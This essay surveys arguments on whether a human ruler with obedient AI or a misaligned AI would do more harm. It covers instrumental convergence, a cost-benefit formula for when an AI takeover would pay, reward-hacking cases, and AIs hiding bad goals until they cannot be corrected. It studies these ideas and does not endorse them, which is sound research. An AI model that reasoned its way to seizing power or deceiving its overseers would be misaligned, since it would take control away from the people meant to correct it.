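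Carlsmith points out that if a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, then differences between people are enough too. Some of his friends, for example, would be content with a future of one endlessly repeated experience. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but if they could remake the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second would leave it empty. Selfish people disagree even more plainly, since each wants good things for themselves. By this reasoning, a future shaped by most other people's values would be as bad for each of us as one shaped by an AI that wants only paper clips.

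Taken further, the argument implies that people couldn't trust even their own future selves with the universe, because their values may shift a little after they read a book or fall in love. In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith describes this as a momentum towards calling more and more agents misaligned, in the sense that nobody could trust them to optimize the universe according to the values they would hold after reflection.

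Carlsmith doesn't accept that everyone is so dangerous. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI devoted to paper clips, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make a world that is good to live in. He also suggests that if differences between people are less disastrous than the argument implies, the same may be true of some differences between people and AIs.

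He worries more about giving any agent that much control. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because laws and rival powers stop anyone from becoming dictator of the universe. A reader of his essay argued that when the population grows from 800 million to 8 billion, each person's share of power falls and there are many more people with different values, but this hardly seems to make anyone's life worse. The example is a good reason not to treat different values as dangerous in themselves. It is less reassuring about obedient AI, because none of the newcomers could overpower everyone else.

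### Whether people would agree on reflection

AI Impacts offers one reply to its own case, which is that people's values might converge if they thought about them for long enough. After years of thought and discussion, the utilitarian might decide that contact with the real world matters, and the Christian might decide that God would prefer people to flourish. They could end up wanting much the same future.

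Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, so they will probably agree with one another more than they would with an AI, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough. If an engineer has false beliefs about steel, her bridge may collapse and show her the mistake. If there are no objective moral facts, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes, nothing similar corrects a person with unusual values, and careful reflection could move two people's values further apart.

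Perhaps people don't need to agree about everything, because a ruler's selfish desires might eventually be satisfied, leaving almost all the world's resources for other people's purposes. Carlsmith regards this as another convenient assumption and asks why developers couldn't give an AI desires that can be satisfied in the same way. It is a fair question for anyone who thinks human rulers are safe because their desires have limits, but assumes that an AI will always want more.

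Convergence would also have to happen before the ruler did anything irreversible, and someone who seized power out of fear or vanity has no obvious reason to spend years examining his values first. If catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment, he would have to conclude not only that his subjects should be happy but also that they should have a say, and then give them one.

### Who holds the view now

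Few people who worry about ambitious humans claim that misaligned AI is harmless. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, discusses both dangers in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, quotes his warning that humanity will soon have "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether our institutions are ready for it.

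As Gizmodo reports, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten mental steps for every one of ours. The dangers he thinks a national security adviser should fear include "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". By separating the last two, he treats misuse as more than a problem of people who want to destroy things. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he puts AI companies, a group that includes Anthropic, in the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they own the data centres, understand the models best and could use their products to brainwash millions of customers.

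The essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* ranks deliberate misuse first among AI risks, largely because of timing. It argues that AI that is very capable but not quite superhuman will arrive before AI that could take over by itself, and that some people will use the earlier AI to do harm as soon as they can. When the image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, users of a less restricted rival, Stable Diffusion, soon made both.

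The essay applies this to an estimate by the philanthropic Future Fund, which had put the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrives by 2070. According to the essay, this figure makes sense only if humanity first survives the deliberate misuse of earlier systems. If the chance of surviving were 60%, for example, the overall risk from loss of control would be 60% of 15%, or 9%, compared with 40% from misuse. But this comparison depends on the assumed chance of surviving. If it were 99%, misuse would account for 1% and loss of control for nearly 15%.

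A reader objected that earlier misuse can prevent a later AI takeover only if it is itself an existential catastrophe, and doubted that AI short of superintelligence could do that much damage. The essay's author suggested that someone might simply tell an AI to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. The reader replied that this would become possible only very shortly before an AI could do it on its own. The same may be true of lasting control over humanity. An AI that could win it for an ambitious owner might be nearly capable of taking it for itself, in which case people would face both dangers at about the same time.

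## The view that a human ruler would do less harm than a misaligned AI

If people face both dangers at about the same time, it matters which takeover would be worse. Someone can accept that many people would seize power if they could and still consider misaligned AI the greater danger, because they expect a human ruler to do much less harm than the AI would.

One reason to expect a human ruler to do less harm than a misaligned AI is that people like many of the same things. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse, but he grants that most people enjoy happiness, games, love and friendship. A ruler who filled the world with his own friends and favourite games would still create some of what other people value. An AI that wanted to run calculations might leave nothing that anyone would recognise as good.

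Most people also care a little about strangers, and a little may be enough if the ruler is very rich. A reader who commented on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse Than AI Takeover* suggested that the benefit people get from wealth is roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The reader's point was that people always want more. But the same model can show why generosity might be cheap. Suppose a ruler controls total resources R, gives everyone else a share s, and puts a weight w on their benefit and 1 − w on his own. He then chooses s to make this as large as possible:

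(1 − w) × ln((1 − s)R) + w × ln(sR)

The ruler's best choice is to give other people a share s of total resources equal to the weight w the ruler places on them, however large the total R is. A ruler who gives other people a weight of 1% therefore hands over 1% of everything. If AI had made the world economy a thousand times larger, that 1% would be ten times what the whole world produces today.

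The result holds only if w is above zero. A ruler who doesn't care about anyone else gives nothing, and greater wealth only gives a ruler who enjoys other people's suffering more ways to cause it.

These reasons, and the fact that rulers usually want living subjects, suggest that people would survive under a human ruler and might live well, but not that he would give anyone else a say. A rich population that had permanently lost its say would still have suffered a catastrophe as defined here, so this view is mainly about how bad the catastrophe would be.

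### Whether secure power improves people

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, Seth Herd (2026) argues that "secure power probably purifies", meaning that absolute power over a superintelligent AI (ASI) would make most rulers better people. He accepts that power has gone together with cruelty in the past, but he blames the struggle to get and keep power.

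He counts a person as "basically good" if they wish others more good than ill, a low standard that he thinks even most psychopaths meet. He expects powerful people to be only somewhat worse than average.

Proponents also argue that circumstances shape how people behave and, over time, what they are like. Kings who lost their thrones risked torture and death for themselves and their families, but the owner of an unrivalled ASI would not have to fear this.

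A human ruler would also have less to gain from exploiting people. Herd uses the example of Russian nobles towards the end of serfdom, who would have become poorer by freeing their serfs. In his account, the nobles were mostly selfish and seldom sadistic. He says he learned about the period entirely by asking two AI models, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

Some of the harm dictatorships did came from bad information. A Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. An honest and extremely capable adviser could have warned Khrushchev that the promise was impossible.

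Finally, the ruler would have decades or centuries to think. Herd expects him to hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and to ask his AI whether they have a point. Most people would choose to be remembered as heroes if that were as easy as being remembered as villains.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a human ruler at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1% to 10% if the ruler is one of the people most likely to gain control. He calls these predictions unreliable and says the psychological literature supports them only indirectly, because nobody has ever held secure and nearly absolute power.

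Herd's figures also depend on his definition of a good outcome, which is one that the people living in it and many thoughtful people today would approve of. A happy population under a permanent dictator could therefore count as good. In comments on the debate that led to the essay, Herd told his opponent that people don't have much say even in a democracy, so he wasn't sure that losing it would make life worse. Anyone who considers even comfortable permanent disempowerment a catastrophe can't use his 90% to 99% as the chance of avoiding one.

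Herd mainly compares one person controlling an ASI with many people each having a powerful AI of their own, rather than directly comparing a human ruler with a misaligned AI. He brings up misalignment mostly as a reason to prefer the single ruler, because more developers would have more chances to build an AI that nobody can control. He would rather not build ASI until people understand it better.

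### Reasons to doubt the improvement

Herd debated a LessWrong user called cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month, and each revised his statement to meet the other's objections, but they still disagreed at the end.

cousin_it thinks rulers treat people worse when the difference in power is larger. His example is Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, although he was the same man with the same character. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with an ASI wouldn't need to take anything from his subjects.

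But a ruler who needs nothing from people may have no particular reason to be generous to them. The model in which a ruler gives away 1% of his resources assumes that they go to people who are already alive. cousin_it points out that he could instead have new creatures made that he likes better, or keep a few people he likes and discard the rest.

Even a ruler who wants to help everyone might do it badly. He might want to cure gay people of being gay, and nobody would be able to stop him. Herd hopes an honest AI would talk the ruler out of such mistakes. He argues that such a capable AI wouldn't flatter the ruler by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. cousin_it thinks rulers will ask, because they have always liked yes-men, and notes that the US government has already demanded that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. Herd concedes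 much of this in a footnote, saying that people avoid those who raise painful questions and may tell a superintelligent AI to be sycophantic for the same reason.

Herd's essay claims that the powerful usually hurt people for profit and only rarely for fun. One reader was unimpressed, arguing that good people won't hurt others even when it is tempting. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce almost anything. Such a ruler would not need to hurt people for rubber or grain, but he might still want sex from people who would refuse him if they could, or praise from people who despise him.

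A ruler's desire for praise seems especially hard to deal with, because only other people can give it. Another reader noted that even safe and comfortable people worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might want to control his subjects' opinions. Herd said the easiest way for a ruler to be liked would be to give people what they want, but that he could instead have the AI force everyone to admire him, which "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". Forced admiration would leave people almost no say, however, because they couldn't disapprove of their ruler, and Herd writes in his essay that controlling people's thinking seems plainly evil.

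### What happens when researchers hand out power

Researchers can test how people use a small amount of power, but not absolute power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, used versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others must accept the result. According to Government Executive (2014), the participants came from a Swiss university, and in the first experiment the researchers chose the leaders at random. These leaders therefore had not fought for the position.

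Leaders could choose an option that was good for the group, or one that paid them more but reduced the total. In an invented example, a leader of three followers might choose between 10 francs for everyone, a total of 40, and 16 for himself with 6 for each follower, a total of 34. The researchers counted selfish choices as corruption.

Bendahan and colleagues varied leaders' power in two ways, through the number of followers and through how much freedom the leader had to impose his will. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, each independently predicted corruption. In the second, with 240 participants, they followed leaders over time. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and began with high testosterone. Honesty was related to how leaders behaved at the start, but it did not protect them from the effect of power.

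This is a problem for Herd's claim that insecurity is what corrupts people. The leaders had complete control over the payouts, so they didn't need to cheat their followers to keep their position, yet power still made them more selfish. But money in the game was scarce, and a leader who treated his followers well earned less. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would behave better if they could be generous while giving up almost nothing, or what centuries of secure rule would do to anyone.

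The hormone result is less certain than the effect of power. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations with social decision-making in a large cohort of young adults* (2024) reports no link between testosterone in the hair of 1,002 people aged 19 to 22 and their choices in four economic games, including the dictator game. The study didn't vary how much power the players had, so it doesn't rule out an effect that appears only in powerful people. Mead and colleagues (2018) also looked for differences between people, starting from the observation that not everyone with power misuses it.

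Other dictator games are a reason for caution about the small weight that people seem to put on strangers. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2026) reports that players give less when they can hide their choices, and often take money from the other player when the rules allow it. Some of their generosity apparently depends on how it looks to others. A ruler who can take whatever he likes, and control what anyone finds out about it, might care about strangers less than his earlier behaviour suggested.

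### Why Davidson leans the other way

Davidson works on the same question at the research organisation Forethought. In a note he describes as rough, he leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still sometimes does. Developers can watch an AI much more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. The AIs of early 2025 seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He expects later ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

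But nobody will choose the winner of a takeover at random. The useful comparison is between the people who would actually seize power and the AIs that would, and both groups are probably worse than average. This makes the spread of values important as well as the average. Suppose we could score five possible people and five possible AIs by how good a future each would create, with 0 for a future that is worth nothing:

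| | Scores | Average of all five | Average of those scoring 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 3 |
| **AIs** | 0, 4, 8, 9, 9 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose we score humans and AIs on how good their values are. The AIs score higher on average, but their scores are more spread out because we know less about the values that training will produce. If only those scoring 3 or less would seize power, the humans who did so would, on average, create a better future than the AIs. Davidson uses two curves and a line to illustrate a similar case, and accepts it as a reason to worry more about AI.

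Davidson then argues that this picture is too simple. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI that badly wanted to cure diseases might seize power to do it. If an AI takes over, its developers have clearly failed to make it corrigible, meaning willing to accept human control and correction, but they may still have given it good aims. In the extreme case where scores had nothing to do with who seized power, the averages for all five would apply, and the AI would lead 6 to 5. Davidson's own view is somewhere in between, because he thinks a takeover would be strong evidence that an AI wasn't corrigible but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

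People's values may also be more spread out than the table suggests. Davidson expects someone who seizes power to be self-obsessed, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. If a sadist with a score of −10 replaced the person who scored 3, the human takeover would be far worse than the AI takeover, even though the AI's future was valued at zero. An AI with strange goals might kill people because they were in its way, but it would have no obvious reason to keep them alive to hurt them. This possibility is the most important part of his case for anyone who thinks some lives are worse than no life.

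He adds that people are more likely than a very capable AI to make enormous mistakes, such as mishandling a threat, although he allows that a ruler who took an AI's advice could do equally well. Some people may also not mind human extinction as such, a position Critch calls "successionism", according to Forethought's newsletter version of the note.

Davidson concedes much to the other side. Like Herd, he thinks selfish people often behave badly because it pays, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better once he felt safe. He also worries that future AIs will be less kind than those he had in mind, because developers will train them mostly on tasks a computer can mark, such as writing software. This could teach an AI to make progress every minute, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't require. If an AI like that took over, it might use the future for something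 efficient that has almost no value to people.

He still expects some kindness to survive, particularly in AIs trained for jobs such as counselling. He suggests training a software AI in a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers. Developers would sometimes check how it treated them. An AI trained this way might care about more than finishing its work if it took over.

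### Replies to Davidson

Several readers who commented on the note accepted parts of its argument but not its conclusion. One said the note had left them thinking a human takeover would probably be better, although with a lot of uncertainty.

A commenter called evhub argued that the answer depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. He thought Davidson would be right if developers kept training AIs mainly on human writing, followed by a little human feedback. But he expected much more training that rewards an AI only for its results, which he thought would probably make Davidson's conclusion false. Davidson replied that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely an AI takeover is, and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. Evhub said it affects both, because whatever gives an AI values that lead it to take over also makes those values worse.

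Another reader objected to Davidson's belief that AIs will care about things humans can understand, because trained systems often learn goals that differ from the ones their developers wanted. A third reader replied that a goal can be wrong without being alien. For example, the AI that chased a coin and lost the race had the wrong goal, but we can easily describe it. The critic agreed and said he expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms, but knew of no strong evidence for this.

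The same critic thought an AI takeover was much more likely to end in extinction than a human one. He argued that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, such as to be loved or feared, and neither is possible if everyone else is dead.

His opponent replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed other people's help, while a ruler with advanced AI could replace his companions with AIs that were funnier, friendlier and braver than any human. If he preferred their company, his wish for human company would no longer protect anyone. The critic admitted this might be right, but guessed that the need for human company is too deep for most people to give up.

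The claim that rulers want living subjects depends on whose admiration they want. AI might satisfy a ruler who wants to be admired by someone, but it won't satisfy one who wants human beings to admire him.

A person can also fear AI more as a cause of extinction but human rulers more as a cause of misery. A commenter on *A question I was thinking about the other evening* thought an AI in control would probably kill everyone, but that the future would probably be nice if it didn't. The commenter thought powerful humans were much less likely to kill everyone, but too comfortable with a world where only the king lives in paradise.

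### What each side assumes about the winner

Those who expect a human ruler to do less harm have to assume that whoever wins power wishes people at least slightly more good than ill. Herd thinks fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but grants that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. The risk depends on how strongly a struggle for power favours them. If 1% of people are malevolent and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to win, the chance of a malevolent winner is 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%. If each is fifty times as likely, it is about 34%. Herd's upper figure of 10% for a horrible outcome therefore corresponds to roughly an elevenfold advantage, if 1% is the right starting point and malevolent rulers never improve.

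Davidson, by contrast, has to assume that an AI could reject its developers' control and still keep much of the kindness they tried to teach it. Good behaviour from an AI that hasn't taken over is limited evidence for this, because even an AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still retrain it or switch it off.

The hope that rulers improve with time depends on the assumption that they won't first do something that prevents it. One reader of the debate thought Herd was picturing a ruler with a small, constant chance each day of asking his AI to help him become wiser, so that he would eventually ask. But the ruler might first ask for something else, such as a change to his own mind that left him with no wish to reconsider. Suppose that each year he has a 2% chance of starting to reflect seriously and a 1% chance of doing something that makes reflection impossible.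 The chance that reflection comes first is 2 / (2 + 1), or two-thirds, even if he lives forever, and it would rise only if the ratio of the two rates changed.

The same reader doubted that comfort makes people reflect, and asked what would become of a three-year-old who got everything he asked for and never faced a challenge. Herd answered that the ruler needn't change his values, because someone with slightly more goodwill than ill will could tell the AI to make people's lives better. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the outcome depend much less on how power changes people and much more on who gets it.

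If Omohundro is right that AI systems would protect their goals, an AI that took over would keep the ones it had, whether good or bad. Human rule has so far been less permanent, because rulers can change their minds and eventually die. A ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI might be able to avoid both, so anyone who expects his rule to improve or end has to assume that he won't use the AI to prevent it.

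## The view that human restraint also weakens the case about AI

Whose takeover would be worse matters only if someone attempts one. Nearly everyone finds money and power useful, yet few people rob banks and hardly any try to rule the world. If the usefulness of money and power so rarely drives people to extremes, it may be a poor reason to expect extremes from AIs. Someone who takes this view can agree that ordinary human ambition is the fair comparison for AI power-seeking, but conclude that we should worry less about AIs rather than more about people.

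### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. He separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
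- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of him. But he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

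He wants his salary every month, so Goal Pursuit is true of him too. Far fewer people would seriously hurt others for money, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail, but also because most don't find world domination appealing.

Carlsmith's argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so its defenders have to show that AIs would care so little about anything else that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power. This is easy to show for an AI with a single final goal and no scruples, since it would have no motive to hold back. It is much harder to show for an AI that cares about many things, as people do.

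### Whether training could go that wrong

Defenders usually answer that a misaligned AI would lack the values that keep people from robbing banks. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't need to overthrow anyone.

He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI cares far too little about human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it may care about disempowerment, but it values something else so much that what it could gain would outweigh the harm. For example, an AI might consider disempowering humanity as bad as losing a billion mathematical proofs, but still do it to gain two billion.

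Training has gone wrong on a small scale many times. Researchers rewarded one AI for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials.

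Thorstad thinks such mistakes are much less likely in AIs trained on human writing about almost every subject. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

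This exchange is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about what a superintelligent AI would do. A fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong. An AI that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to give the right answer, as Thorstad acknowledges when he discusses how hard it is to detect bad goals. His better point is that, although the examples show AIs can learn the wrong goal, learning to hoard keys is far less extreme than being willing to disempower humanity.

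### What the theorem leaves out

Defenders can also appeal to the theorem by Turner and colleagues that most ways of arranging rewards favour keeping options open. Thorstad objects that this is mainly a result about avoiding shutdown. It may help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why the AI would try.

He also shows that the same counting can produce a reassuring answer. Suppose the left-hand path at the fork no longer lets the robot switch itself off but leads to "Dreamland", where it can settle in any of nine places and count sheep. The right-hand path still leads to a workshop, a library and a garden. If all 12 outcomes are equally likely to be the robot's favourite, there is a 9 in 12 chance that it should go to Dreamland and stay there, harming nobody.

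If defenders accept this result, offering AIs a large enough Dreamland seems to be an easy way to make them safe. If they reply that a sensible robot would see little difference between nine places to count sheep and one, they can no longer predict what the robot will do by counting outcomes. They need to know which differences it cares about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

Thorstad's strongest objection concerns how agents come to have their values. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, a crime comes first in 18 of the 24 possible orderings, but this doesn't make him more dangerous, because his values came from his upbringing and moral understanding rather than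 a random choice among orderings.

Training doesn't produce an AI's values at random either, but the theorem can't show how reliably training produces good ones.

None of this shows that a misaligned AI would be safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask us to suppose that superintelligent aliens able to enslave or destroy humanity are on their way to Earth, and that every argument about what they want is flawed. We would still be right to worry, because most goals such powerful beings might have would be bad for us. The comparison is weaker if training usually succeeds in making AI care about people, because nobody has trained the aliens to do so.

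### Whether extreme power is worth having

Even an AI with random goals might not want extreme power. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would still favour some kinds of choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their present desires. This supports part of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

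Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think his argument settles much about dangerous AIs, because it deals mostly with single decisions and they expect the dangerous cases to involve a series of them. An AI that takes over a power station today, for example, can use the electricity in everything it does later.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin disputes Bostrom's claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin argues that it isn't supported by philosophers' accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal, as putting up an intact umbrella promotes staying dry. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the argument, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, and taking extreme power generally isn't better than taking a moderate amount.

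Suppose an AI has to organise a museum's records by Friday, and has a 95% chance of finishing with the computer it already has. Seizing a data centre would raise that chance to 99% if nobody stopped it, but there is a 10% risk that someone would catch it and switch it off first. Its overall chance of success would then be 90% of 99%, or about 89%, so it does better by leaving the data centre alone.

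The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about states. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about the people who live in them. They suggest that AIs might likewise want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction. The example is less reassuring because states also have armed rivals and trading partners, which give even an indifferent government reasons to hold back.

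Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply to Sharadin that a sufficiently superior AI could disempower humanity easily, so it would lose little by trying. In the museum example, if the risk of being caught fell from 10% to 1%, seizing the data centre would give the AI a 98% chance of success. The power grab would then be worthwhile even for this modest goal, if the AI cared about nothing else.

They also expect developers to build AIs with open-ended goals, much like the ones Bales calls broadly-scoped, for which extreme resources would often be more useful than moderate ones. An AI could seek power even if that weren't the best way to reach its goal. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they look after their health in other ways too. Similarly, an AI that can do many things at once could work directly on its task while also gathering power.

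This reply depends on the AI being much stronger than the people around it. So does the contrast with earlier, more hopeful arguments about common means, several of which Sharadin describes. On one reading of Kant, people have limited strength and intelligence, so they will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, which gives them a reason to want a world in which people help one another. An AI that never needed anyone's help wouldn't have this reason.

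### When taking over would pay

In later work, Carlsmith treats takeover as a choice with costs and benefits. To make it rationally, an AI has to be able to plan and carry out its plans. It must also care about what happens in the world, over a long enough period for it to take power and then use it. Even then, it should try to take over only if this looks better than the best it can get peacefully. A simplified version of the condition is:

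p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > B

Here p is the chance of success, S is how much the AI values success, and F is how much it values the result of a failed attempt. C is the strength of its inhibitions against what it would have to do, such as lying or killing. B is how much it values its best peaceful alternative.

Suppose success is worth 100, failure 0 and the peaceful alternative 60. An agent with no inhibitions should try if its chance of success is above 60%. If inhibitions reduce the value of trying by 20, the chance has to be above 80%, and if they reduce it by more than 40, the agent should never try. When the chance of success is 1%, none of them should try, so an observer who saw them all behaving peacefully couldn't tell which ones had inhibitions.

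Most people have no easy way to rule the world, so their restraint is little evidence of what they would do with overwhelming strength. Carlsmith's analogy is that very few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Great capability can also make an AI's inhibitions less effective. An AI that refuses to lie might find a plan for gaining power that requires no lies, or one whose deceptions it doesn't count as lies. Developers may be able to give an AI an inhibition that blocks its only route to power, but blocking hundreds of routes is much harder.

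Carlsmith partly agrees with the sceptics. He calls the discussion of instrumental convergence in his 2021 report one of its weakest parts, and he now thinks the argument that an AI would try to take over is very clean only if the AI could do so very easily and in many ways. For weaker AIs, he sees a set of problems that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

One reader objected that if powerful agents with different values had a standing reason to overthrow one another, as the usual argument for AI takeover implies, history would contain far more violent attempts than it does. The reader's own values differed from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world had not violently disempowered the reader.

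The reader argued that takeovers are hard, and also that even an easy one might be worse than growing rich through lawful trade. An AI that wants paper clips should stay peaceful if taking over would leave it with one paper clip fewer. In the formula, the peaceful alternative is then worth almost as much as success, so a small downside is enough to prevent an attempt.

Another participant answered that Carlsmith had already allowed for these costs by assuming that takeover would be very easy and almost certain to succeed. AIs might also gain control without violence, for example by spreading an ideology that leads people to submit to them. Someone else pointed out that the possibility of trade and compromise did not save the Neanderthals.

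The historical record is less reassuring than the objection suggests, because it mostly covers people who were roughly equal in strength or needed one another. When one side was far stronger, as in the colonial conquests that Nielsen discusses, that side was often much less restrained.

### Why near-absolute power is easier to predict

Ease also matters in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which gives a more general mathematical treatment of power. In its model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events, and it has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the final outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

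Real choices are rarely so simple, because most of them open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers:

| | Power to rule out one outcome | Power to favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Resulting chances** | 1/3 for each of the other three | 1/2 for the favoured outcome, 1/6 for each of the others |
| **Agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally** | Avoids it for certain | Avoids it 5 times in 6 |
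| **Agent that wants only one outcome** | Gets it 1 time in 3 | Gets it 1 time in 2 |

An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out an outcome than favour one, while an agent that is hard to please has the opposite preference. Tarsney uses choices like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose if we know nothing about their goals.

The disagreement disappears if the agents can have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because both would get exactly what they want. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to an AI that has a good chance of gaining such power than to one in a world like ours. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for anything close to it, and seeking power is often risky and rules out a quiet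 private life.

This is a good reason not to infer too much from human restraint, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the old lady. Tarsney assumes random goals to represent ignorance, and doesn't claim real AIs will have them. Developers might give an AI an aversion to seeking power, or values so close to ours that its power would do no harm.

Even absolute power can be what Bales calls power-to, which one person can have without anyone else losing out. Tarsney imagines friends who all want the same pizza toppings but are so deferential that any of them could get different ones just by asking. They would have to compete for power only if they disagreed about the toppings and refused to give way.

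### One person copied a billion times

To separate human values from human weakness, we can imagine a person with the strengths of an AI. In a thought experiment from an online discussion, someone uploads the mind of a randomly chosen American to a computer, runs it at a thousand times normal speed and makes a billion copies. The copies work throughout the economy, and continual training makes them more capable every week. After a few years they practically run the world, and could easily take control from the companies and governments that created them.

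The participant who proposed this gave gut estimates for four kinds of mind in that position:

| Mind | Chance that it seizes power | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **A modern American** | 90% | 15% |
| **A person from the past 10,000 years** | 96% | 25% |
| **An intelligent octopus from another Earth** | 98% | 75% |
| **An artificial neural network** | 98% | 95% |

On these estimates, the human is almost as likely as the AI to seize power but much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who accepts the estimates would not expect human restraint to survive great strength, but could still think a human ruler would do less harm than a misaligned AI.

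Another participant asked people to imagine being the copied human on a planet of octopuses, and questioned why they would exterminate the octopuses when letting them live would require almost no sacrifice. The proposer answered that many people might be less generous, and gave factory farming as an example of how the powerful treat the weak.

A third participant agreed that an enslaved person would take over the world to escape, but didn't think this had much to do with AI. The 90% may therefore reflect captivity more than ambition. This participant added that the training might make the copies enjoy their work, in which case they probably wouldn't seize power.

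### Values, fear and opportunity

The argument from human restraint depends on what holds people back. If it is mostly their values, as Thorstad says of himself and the bank, many people would behave well even with overwhelming power, and an AI with similar values probably would too. But an AI would have those values only if training had instilled them, so this explanation is much less reassuring about badly misaligned AIs than about well-trained ones.

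Fear of punishment and defeat can restrain an AI that people are able to switch off, but that fear would fade as the AI became stronger, as it would for a president whose obedient AI could defeat any opponent. Restraint that comes from lack of opportunity isn't reassuring in either case, because it doesn't show that the AI or the president would turn down a chance to seize the world.

Some people don't seek power because they would find ruling tedious. An AI could have some of its copies govern while the others proved theorems, and a person with an obedient AI could leave most of the governing to it. A dislike of governing would therefore restrain either of them less than it restrains people now.

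Even if values explain most human restraint, they could still fail to prevent a human takeover if enough people had the means, because small risks add up across people. The same happens when control of an obedient AI keeps changing hands. If 300 people, chosen independently, each had a 1% chance of accepting an opportunity to seize the world, the probability that at least one would accept would be about 95%. If a particular AI has a 1% chance of having values that would lead it to accept, making 300 identical copies leaves the probability at about 1%, although all 300 might then act together. Using many differently trained AIs would make the risks add up again.

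## How many people want great power, and how many take it

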